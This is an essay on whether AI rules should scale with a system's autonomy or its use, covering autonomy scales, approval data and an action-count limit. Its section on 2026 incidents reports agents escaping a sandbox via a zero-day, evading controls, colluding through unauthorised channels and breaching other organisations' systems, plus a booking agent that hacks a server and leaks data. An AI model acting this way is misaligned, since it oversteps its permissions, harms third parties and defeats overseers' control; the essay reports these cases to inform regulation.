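# Whether AI regulation should target a system's autonomy or the assistance it gives to people

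## What a rule can sort AI systems by

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually set strict rules for some systems and light rules, or none, for others, so their drafters have to choose a fact to sort by. One proposal, autonomy-based grading, would make the rules stricter the more a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving them. A related proposal would relax the rules for decision support, which is software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. The main alternative to both is application-based grading, in which the rules depend on what people use a system for, such as hiring or credit, regardless of whether a person or the system makes the decision. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts mainly by application.

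Lawmakers could also sort AI systems by source of risk or by developer. Schuett (2021), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, thought the term "AI" was too loose to use in legislation and advised naming the sources of risk instead: a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically acting on its surroundings. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate companies rather than systems, covering any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Their proposal is meant for the most powerful general models, not for narrow tools such as software that processes insurance claims. A developer's budget is a poor guide to what can go wrong with such tools.

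In the United States, members of Congress are now writing bills specifically about AI agents. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reported in early September that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler were introducing a bill on security standards, after agents running on an OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Later that month, IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported that the two lawmakers' legislation aimed to set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. An opinion piece prompted by the same breach, Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, argues that an assistant that summarises a memo should face lighter regulation than an agent that can run code, make purchases or change infrastructure on its own.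 In the research literature, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes using the extent of autonomous operation as a measure alongside limits on training compute.

### Autonomy, agents and applications

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and efficacy as how much a system can change its surroundings. The two are different, since a program can run unattended for weeks and change nothing that matters. Two of their examples of efficacy also illustrate autonomy. A financial program may only recommend trades, or it may execute trades worth millions of dollars by itself. A medical program may suggest a diagnosis to a physician, or it may give the treatment through connected devices. The programs that recommend or suggest are decision support, where the two ideas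 overlap because the system changes nothing until a person acts on its advice.

Autonomy is also separate from skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision independent of capability. A developer can require a user's approval before every step a model takes, or let the same model run without any. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) gives AlphaFold as an example of skill without autonomy. Google DeepMind's program predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, but takes no actions of its own. A law that sorts systems by autonomy therefore has to classify each product as configured, because the underlying model may have no fixed level of autonomy.

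An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. An agent asked to book a trip searches for flights, compares them, fills in the forms and pays. However, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term. They compared OpenAI's definition ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf") with Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that calls a language model to finish an errand arguably meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

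An agent also doesn't have to be very autonomous. The booking agent would still be an agent if it stopped for a person's approval before paying. Because "agentic" is a loose word, a statute can define its own term instead. According to Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act gives a special status to software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform for them. It is much easier to check whether a user gave that authorisation than whether the software is "agentic".

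A rule can sort AI systems by application, meaning what they are used for. The same text model can draft birthday cards in one product and assess loan applicants in another. A regulator cannot watch every use in advance, so the EU AI Act relies on a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follows the Act in defining this as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a provider whose sales material promotes the use it disclaims. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. Systems intended for certain listed uses in eight areas, including employment, fall into the Act's strict category, which it calls high-risk.

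The Act's definition of an AI system includes only software that operates with "varying levels of autonomy". *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) quotes the Act's explanation of this phrase: "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Once software meets the definition, its level of autonomy does not decide whether it is high-risk.

### Two meanings of assistance

"Assistance" can refer to a system's role in a decision, where the system advises and a person decides. It can also refer to uplift, which is how much the system increases what a person can do, for good or harm.

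When assistance describes a system's role, it is the reverse of autonomy. The more a person directs and approves, the less the system does on its own, so ranking systems from most to least autonomous also ranks them from least to most assistive. A lawmaker who wants strict rules for autonomous systems and one who wants lenient rules for systems that advise would therefore sort systems the same way.

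The autonomy scale does not measure uplift. A chatbot with no tools, for example, operates in what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a "mediated" environment, where it affects the world only through a person who reads its answer and acts on it. This makes the chatbot low in autonomy, but its answer may still help a chemist find a contaminated reagent in an afternoon instead of a month. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix allows for this by giving the same grade to a system with comprehensive influence through human intermediaries and to one with intermediate influence that handles physical objects directly.

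Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly sophisticated autonomous agent that has none of the dangerous, unpublished data on making biological threats. The other is much weaker overall but has some of that data. A rule that ranked the models by autonomy would put the agent first, while a rule that ranked them by how much they help someone who wants a weapon would probably put the weaker model first. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the example to make a different point, that two models can be dangerous in combination.

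"It only assists" is therefore an argument about the system's role. It may be a good argument for lighter rules if the person who decides can catch the system's mistakes. It doesn't show that the person should have the help, since a system that leaves every decision to a would-be poisoner can still give him very good advice.

### Triggers, duties and who must prove what

Strictness about autonomy and leniency about advice are different policies in law, even if they use the same scale, because a statute separates triggers from duties. A trigger is the fact about a system that makes a rule apply. A duty is what the rule then requires of someone, such as keeping logs or testing for bias. The Future of Life Institute lists triggers and duties in separate columns of a table. Its main trigger is how many of three traits (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree. The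 duties range from none for a system strong in no trait, through safety audits, to formal mathematical verification for a system strong in all three.

Under a scheme like this, a system starts with no duties and gains them as it crosses each threshold, so an authority that wants to enforce a duty will ordinarily have to show that the system crossed the relevant threshold. An exemption for decision support removes duties that otherwise apply to every system in some class, and a provider who wants the exemption has to show that its tool only advises.

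The EU AI Act contains an exemption of this second shape, though a stingier one than friends of decision support would want. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system with a listed use can take it out of the high-risk category by demonstrating one of four things:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves work that a person has already finished;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review;
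- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. On this reading, a tool that recommends an outcome in a specific case does more than preparatory work. A system that profiles individuals can never use the exemption. The provider itself assesses whether a system qualifies, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities.

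A law that adds duties and a law that removes them can cover the same systems when everyone agrees on the facts, but they can produce different results when the facts are in doubt. Suppose a firm sells a trading program that tells the client what it is about to buy and goes ahead unless the client objects within ten minutes. If the statute adds duties for programs that trade without approval, the regulator has to show that ten minutes of silence is not approval. If the statute covers all trading programs and exempts those that only advise, the firm has to show that silence is approval. When neither side can prove its point, the program avoids the added duties under the first statute but remains bound by the second. Who has to prove the point matters more because the evidence, such as how often clients open the message and how often they object, is in the firm's own records.

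A legislature can reduce the difficulty of proof by writing a presumption into the law, and some facts are easy to prove without one. The Common Dreams piece emphasizes that a system either can or cannot reach a protected database, which seems right for permissions. It is harder to prove whether the person using the system really makes the decision, because that depends on what the person does when busy. In such cases, who bears the burden of proof may alone decide the outcome.

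A law can also require human oversight without using human involvement to decide which systems it covers, as the EU AI Act does. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for, so it "has no effect" on whether the system is high-risk. Yet Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It makes sense to keep oversight separate from classification. If a reviewer's presence exempted a system from the law, a provider could hire someone to click "confirm" and avoid any rule about whether that reviewer could do the job. The Commission says expressly that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. It does accept that the person's role can matter slightly to classification, because it may help to show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory.

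A statute can also use autonomy to decide who owes a duty. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank brief, proposes shifting liability for harm from the user to the developer as the user's control over an agent falls. A law could adopt that rule and still choose which agents it covers by some other criterion.

### Six cases

Six invented cases make the gradings easier to compare. In four of them, an employer uses the same hiring model, which checks CVs against a job description.

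| Case | What the system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| CV formatter | Puts every CV into a common layout in a searchable database | A recruiter reads the files and chooses |
| CV ranker | Scores all applicants and lists them in order | A recruiter can open any file and overrule the order |
| Pre-screener | Rejects the lower-scoring half | A recruiter chooses among the rest and never sees the rejected files |
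| Automated recruiter | Advertises the job, screens, interviews and makes the offer | The employer describes the vacancy and sets the pay |
| Photo agent | Sorts a private photo library overnight and deletes duplicates | The owner may look at the result |
| Laboratory chatbot | Answers questions about experiments | The user decides what to do and does it |

The hiring cases all involve the same model and application but differ in autonomy, from almost none in the formatter to nearly complete in the automated recruiter. The ranker and the pre-screener closely resemble two examples in the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples for the AI Act. One tool produces a "top 5" or sorts applicants into "high fit" and "low fit", and recruiters keep the discretion to override it. The other runs background checks, and employers may use its "high risk" flags to exclude applicants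 before anyone opens their files, although human review is formally part of the process. Ranking can also amount to rejection in practice. If a recruiter receives 400 applications and opens only the top 20, the other 380 applicants are rejected because of their rank.

The photo agent has a great deal of autonomy but can do little harm beyond deleting a photo that has no other copy. The laboratory chatbot never acts, but depending on who is asking, it might help a student rescue a cell culture or help someone else grow a pathogen.

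## How autonomy is defined and measured

A rule that gets stricter as a system's autonomy increases needs a scale that lets two inspectors reach the same rating for the same product. Engineers have written autonomy scales since the 1970s, but mostly for designers, who can tolerate more vagueness than courts can.

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate submersibles and their mechanical arms, and of how the operator's role changes as a computer takes over more of the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers the person every option, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single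 suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

The trading program described earlier, which buys unless the client objects within ten minutes, is at level 6. The scale doesn't determine whether silence counts as approval, but it has a separate level for systems that act unless someone objects, so a legislature could set a legal threshold just above or just below that level.

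Parasuraman and colleagues also changed what the levels apply to. They divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and let a designer automate each to a different degree. The four hiring products from the previous section all use the same model, but they score very differently:

| Product | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
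|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV formatter | High | None | None | None |
| CV ranker | High | High | Suggests an order | None |
| Pre-screener | High | High | Alone for the rejected half, shortlist only for the rest | Alone for the rejected half, none for the rest |
| Automated recruiter | High | High | High | High |

A single autonomy level can't show that the pre-screener works differently for different applicants. It decides and acts alone on the half it rejects, which puts it at level 7 or higher for them. For the other half, it only gives the recruiter a shorter list, which is level 3. The average of 7 and 3 is level 5, which describes a system that acts only with a person's approval, and the pre-screener never works that way. Using the highest level would avoid this mistake, but it would also group the pre-screener with the automated recruiter, which interviews people and makes them offers.

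### Scales for AI agents

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. They illustrate their five levels with an imaginary agent whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent's model, its tools and the user's request stay the same at every level.

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
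- Level 2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off on a consequential action.
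- Level 5, observer: the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Levels 3 and 4 differ only slightly. A level 3 agent asks what kind of report the user would like, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The agent's abilities don't change from one level to the next, which supports the framework's separation of autonomy from capability. The separation has limits in practice, because a model that loses track of its task after five steps would be useless as a level 5 agent, although a careless company could still sell it as one.

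Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their six levels of autonomy, A.0 to A.5, from the scale for self-driving cars. The levels depend on how many tasks a system can perform alone and what the person in charge must be ready to do. At A.2, that person must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, the system performs most tasks independently but relies on the person for critical decisions, and at A.4 it performs all tasks independently, but only in certain circumstances. The scale is ambiguous because "can" could refer to a system's abilities or to what its set-up allows. A model able to run a whole project would rate high by its abilities but low by its set-up if its developer made it stop for approval at every step.

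*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026), written by ExxonMobil employees, proposes separate scales for what a system is able to do and what it is allowed to do. The capability rating, from C1 to C5, limits how much autonomy the company can allow. The company then chooses an allowed level, from A1 ("hands on") to A5 ("mind off"), based on whether the risk is acceptable and whether people can reverse the system's actions. The paper applies this method to two systems that the company already uses. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run whole workflows unsupervised (C4), but the company only lets it act under supervision (A3) because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3), but it may only advise (A2) because nobody can undo a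 wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

This seems the clearest of the three schemes for a company deciding how to run its own software, but it suits a regulator less well. The company sets the allowed level based on its own assessment of risk, so a law triggered by that level would let each company determine which rules it had to follow. An inspector could at least check the product against a declared level.

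The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, treats A.3 on the scale adapted from driving as equivalent to level 2 on the user-role scale. ExxonMobil's A3 is different again, because it includes agents that act without approval as long as someone can reverse the result. The names conflict too. Among the scales Lassiter and Bent compare, "consultant" means the user in one and the AI in another. A statute that covered "level 3 and above" would therefore have to define level 3 itself.

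### Testing agents and reading their code

Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to certify agents' autonomy levels, and they propose finding each agent's level by experiment. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, then more hands-on help, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level.

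This procedure appears to make an agent's autonomy level depend on its capability. Suppose a company runs an error-prone agent unattended. The agent would need a lot of help to reach the target, so it would get a low autonomy level on the test, even though nobody helps it in real use. The result also depends on the tasks and success rate that the tester picks.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues rate agents without running them, which costs less and avoids the risk of an agent doing damage during the test. They read the code that connects a language model to its tools and users, and grade five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: what actions the system can take, and how well its environment contains them. The other three concern oversight: whether the developer fixed the sequence of steps in advance, how often the system consults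 a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing. Some of the evidence is a single setting, such as the one for human input in AutoGen, the open-source framework they studied, which can be "always", "terminate" (the agent keeps going until someone ends the run) or "never".

For the pilot, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight applications got the highest grade for actions, and seven got it for human input, meaning their working agents never consult the user. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human input. It was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools, which the framework's settings don't show. This is a serious weakness for a legal test, because a company and a regulator with opposite interests probably won't agree on what a program can do if trained researchers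 can't.

Code inspection also misses behavior that appears only when the system runs, such as how an agent adjusts to its user's replies or what it does with outside data. Even the value "always" can be misleading, since an agent that seeks human input after every step may continue after a delay if its developer has set up an automatic reply. Any statute would also have to settle whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. Cihon and colleagues leave this question open, but suggest that the answer might depend on the kind of action that follows the approval.

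### What usage records show

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reported how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which is some evidence that capability alone doesn't determine how autonomously people let an agent work. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the current figures are probably higher.

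People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking each step in advance and started watching for problems.

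Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is best treated as an upper limit, because the model that classified the actions sometimes wrongly labeled them as having human involvement. However, the figure may also miss people who review the results at a stage that Anthropic can't observe.

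Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Claude Code's autonomy could therefore be put at 30% or 80%, depending on which decisions are counted. The user's skill also mattered, with a typical instruction setting off about five actions when it came from a novice and about twelve when it came from an expert.

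A regulator could ask companies to report a ratio instead of a level. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for chemistry, suggests dividing the number of points where a person must step in by the number of consequential decisions:

R = N(gates) / N(decisions)

An agent that makes 40 such decisions and must stop for a person at 10 of them would score 0.25. The score depends on which interventions are counted. *MatHarness* (2026), on automated research in materials science, separates one-time interventions from the steering that every run requires. A one-time intervention might be a technical correction that the team then writes into the agent's reusable instructions. A company that counted both kinds in the first month would make its system look less autonomous than it will be by the sixth month.

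### Settings, rubber stamps and teams of agents

Users can change a product's level of autonomy after the sale, so an inspector who has chosen a scale must still decide which settings to rate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. The seller can also change the level. In August 2026, Anthropic switched new sessions on several subscription plans from asking the user about each action to an automated check that blocks risky ones. This gave customers who had never chosen a setting a more autonomous product.

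Many products don't have a single autonomy level. Staufer and colleagues, who used public documents and did not test the products, found that the same chat window can range from answering questions (level 1 on the user-role scale) to taking actions on websites (level 4). HubSpot's business agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designed them and at level 5 once they ran on automatic triggers.

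A law could rate each product at the highest level its settings allow, but then a large share of agents would be rated near the top and the scale would barely distinguish between them. Rating the default setting would reward a company for shipping a cautious default that most customers soon switch off. Rating each deployment as the customer runs it would be the most accurate, but it would make thousands of customers classify a system they know less about than its maker does.

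Users can also approve requests without checking them. A level 4 agent whose user approves everything is effectively a level 5 agent, and Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. They aren't necessarily being careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands.

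A controlled test by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which one approval request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so people with more to lose may do better. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. A rule that treated human approval as the mark of low autonomy would have put lighter duties on systems that relied on it, even though human approval let more of the dangerous commands through.

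None of the ratios above would detect this, because a required approval counts the same whether the reviewer studies the request or approves it without reading it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes asking for evidence about the reviewers: how long they take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice faulty proposals that a tester has planted and will block before they do any harm. The planted errors are the most informative of these, because a low rejection rate may only mean that the agent is good, and a long review time may only mean that the reviewer was away.

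The remaining difficulty is that several agents with little autonomy can form a very autonomous system. Zheng and colleagues rate each component of ExxonMobil's data-repair system C3 and the whole system C4. Each component handles a bounded job, but a supervising agent connects them, so a request to "find and fix data gaps" leads to detection, diagnosis and repair. Cihon and colleagues found two applications in which one agent consulted a person but the agents that did the work ran without human involvement. Checking only whether a person was involved somewhere in the system would have missed this.

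An employer could build a similar system from simple tools. One tool ranks the CVs, another drafts a rejection for everyone below fiftieth place, and a third sends everything in the drafts folder at midnight. Each does little by itself, but together they reject applicants without anyone deciding to. This problem particularly affects the user-role scale, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI. An agent could rate low on their scale by asking another AI for approval at every step, with no human involved.

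The obvious remedy is to rate the whole system, as Zheng and colleagues recommend, but the rater has to be able to see all of it. Anthropic has no reliable way to link the separate requests that a customer's software sends to its models, so it often can't tell whether a thousand requests come from a thousand small tools or one large agent. Usually only the business that assembled the parts knows.

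### Whether autonomy fits on one line

Some critics reject the idea of levels. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single scale from human control to full automation makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. He would treat control and automation as separate dimensions, so that a system can be high on both. A phone camera sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override the settings. The experienced Claude Code users fit his argument fairly well, since they approved fewer individual steps but intervened more often.

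His argument doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. An agent that acts without approval is just as autonomous if someone can stop it, so a rule about autonomy should also account for what control people still have. If the photo agent that deletes duplicates overnight kept them in a recoverable folder for a month, its user would have more control, but a scale that counts approvals would rate both versions the same.

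Researchers who study how people work with machines question the evidence behind the older scales. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that existing models of levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained, artificial situations to real operating environments. This weakens the case for any rule that assumes people will supervise a system the way its level describes.

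The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, made a similar complaint in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It concluded that level schemes were of little help to designers because they focused on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator worked together. They also implied that a machine stays at one level for an entire mission. The Board still wanted the military to use more autonomy, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* noted.

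The Board recommended replacing levels with a framework of three facets, one of which concerns the scope of control. Its definition of autonomy, quoted in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), is a capability that makes "a particular action of a system" automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing. Under this definition, autonomy belongs to an action, so the same aircraft can have a lot of it when holding its course and none when choosing a target. A legislature could also define a trigger for regulation by naming an action, such as rejecting job applicants whose files nobody has opened. An inspector can check for this in an employer's access logs without first deciding what level the hiring system is.

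## The argument for stricter rules as autonomy rises

The argument for autonomy-based grading has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If no person directs or approves what a system does, nobody corrects its errors in time.
2. An autonomous system acts faster and more often than a supervised one, so an error does more damage before anyone notices it.
3. A long chain of actions can end in harm even when every action in it is harmless.
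4. The law should therefore require more oversight of a system the more autonomous it is.

In November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission on science and ethics called for stronger safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reported that six cybersecurity agencies in five English-speaking countries warned that greater autonomy can increase cyber risk and told organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks. The agencies also advised against giving agents broad access to sensitive data, which is a limit on access rather than autonomy.

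### Errors that nobody corrects

Small errors add up over a long task, as Feng and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error that nobody corrects ruins the job. Over 100 steps, the agent finishes properly only about 37% of the time. If a supervisor has a catch rate of 50%, meaning that the supervisor notices and corrects half of the errors before they do harm, the figure rises to about 61%. (This is the present author's calculation, and it assumes that errors are independent.)

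However, a supervisor may catch far fewer errors than that. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, while an automated check blocked 89%. With those catch rates, the agent in the example would finish properly 42% of the time under human supervision and 90% of the time under the automated check. Ordinary errors differ from planted dangerous commands, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that removing the person may do little harm if a good automated check takes over.

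*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, recommended separate "AI Guardians" to supervise other AI systems, because people can't follow the reasoning of opaque software or stop it within a split second. People would keep the final authority to shut everything down. Feng and colleagues add that human intervention can sometimes make the result worse, for example when an analysis is too complicated for the person to understand.

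A supporter of autonomy-based grading can accept all this and argue instead that errors do more harm when nothing reliable catches them, and that a system acting without a person has lost one possible check. Regulators could then ask the developer to show what has replaced that check and how well it works. This seems right, but it means that two equally autonomous agents could deserve different treatment if their replacement checks differ.

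### Speed and volume

According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, people often correct their mistakes before they escalate because they work slowly and on a small scale. Agents have no such natural limit. An employee who misreads a refund policy might overpay ten customers in a morning, while an agent making the same mistake could overpay ten thousand.

However, speed and autonomy are different. The CV ranker can score ten thousand applicants in minutes without rejecting any of them. A chatbot that gives a million people the same wrong advice about a medicine can do a lot of damage, even though each person decides whether to follow it. Supporters of stricter rules can reply that the damage happens more slowly when people have to act on the advice themselves, and that some will check it first. An agent that acts directly removes that delay. Still, a legislature worried mainly about speed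 could limit it directly, for instance by capping the number of payments an agent can make in an hour, without measuring autonomy.

### Chains of harmless steps

Suppose an agent is helping a contractor test some software. It copies a customer database to a test server, then opens the server to the contractor's network. Each step is normal on its own, but together they let the contractor read every customer's file.

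Asking a person to approve each step might not help, because the reviewer would see two reasonable requests an hour apart. They would be more likely to notice the problem in a plan that showed both steps together. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which seems consistent with this. If long chains are the main worry, the legal test should be whether anyone reviews the whole chain, and the number of approvals is a poor guide to that.

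Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only when other things are equal. The photo agent that deletes duplicates overnight is more autonomous than the pre-screener that rejects half of all job applicants, but few people would want stricter rules for the photo agent. A more defensible conclusion is that when two systems have the same use and access, the more autonomous one needs more oversight. Autonomy can then add to the requirements on a system without being their only basis.

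### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* reported that they evaded technical controls, worked together through unauthorised channels and compromised systems they weren't meant to reach. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot". According to TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear*, an agent escaped its supposedly sealed environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic then reported three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

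These incidents are good evidence that agents can do harm before anyone stops them. They also weaken the argument in the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay that smart machines have no reason to misbehave because they have no goals of their own. An agent can cause harm while pursuing a goal its user assigned. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has made a similar point about agents in finance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reported that some agents have gained access to sensitive systems and data "even in pursuit of legitimate aims".

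The incidents are weaker evidence for the premise about harmless steps. Exploiting an unknown flaw to leave a sealed environment is harmful in itself, and a person who understood the request would have refused it. The same is true of an example in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, in which a woman tells her assistant to book a class at midnight. The server with her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning record shows that it would normally have checked with her, but it decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

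Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the reports don't include the number of similar agents that ran without trouble. The FCA plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), which should help. An October 2026 survey of British financial firms found that 80% of the 105 that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

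The July incident happened during testing, so a law that applied only after a company released an agent to customers would have come too late.

### Why computing power is a poor measure of an agent

A law that grades agents by autonomy needs a way to measure it. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research proposes counting the actions an agent takes without human intervention. Osogami is concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe, and starts by criticizing the usual measure for powerful models.

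That measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since repealed, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training compute predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well, because most of them share the same basic design and differ mainly in size and data. It is also easy to estimate:

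C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. This gives nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

An agent does much of its reasoning after training, while it works on a task. It may search through thousands of possible plans before it acts. A longer search can make it more capable without changing its training compute.

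A regulator could instead limit inference compute, the calculations a model performs while in use. Osogami gives four reasons why this wouldn't be enough:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute, and the answer depends on the model, the task and the search method.
- Several people can run copies of one agent without knowing about each other. Because the search is partly random, more copies make it likelier that one of them will find a "solution" that breaks an important constraint.
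- It is unclear where one run ends. An agent can store its results, and another agent can use them later.
- An agent can retrain its model on the plans that its search found. It can then produce in one cheap step what used to take a lot of computation.

None of this makes training compute useless, and Osogami would keep it as one part of a broader system of regulation.

### A limit on consecutive actions

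Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. Under the proposed rule, sequences of T actions are acceptable once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, whatever the starting situation. The agent may then take up to T actions in a row by itself. After that, it must either stop or continue under a person's careful supervision.

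Suppose the evidence shows that all nine-step sequences carry very low risk. The agent may then take ten steps but not eleven, because ten-step sequences have only been shown to carry low risk, and the rule requires very low risk before adding a step. Osogami suggests using the agent at ten steps for a while. If it behaves well, regulators can treat ten-step sequences as very low risk and allow eleven.

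Actions are counted because nobody can observe everything about the world. Much research on safe AI involves marking certain states of the world as unsafe and keeping the agent away from them. This works in a simple simulated environment, but nobody can list every situation that might lead to a global catastrophe. However, developers know which actions they have made available to the agent, and the agent can record the ones it takes.

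The rule assumes that no single action can cause a catastrophe if the world is in a safe state, so developers have to exclude actions such as launching a nuclear weapon. It also assumes that a strongly acceptable sequence of actions leaves the world in a safe state. If both assumptions hold, an agent can safely add one more action to such a sequence.

Osogami also offers a more general justification, which covers compute thresholds as well. Let g(z) be the unknown danger of z, which could be a model or a sequence of actions, and call z acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. Assume that similar things are similarly dangerous, so that the difference in danger between z and z₀ is never greater than the distance d(z, z₀) between them. If z₀ is safe by a margin of ε, then g(z₀) ≤ −ε. For anything within a distance of ε from z₀:

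g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

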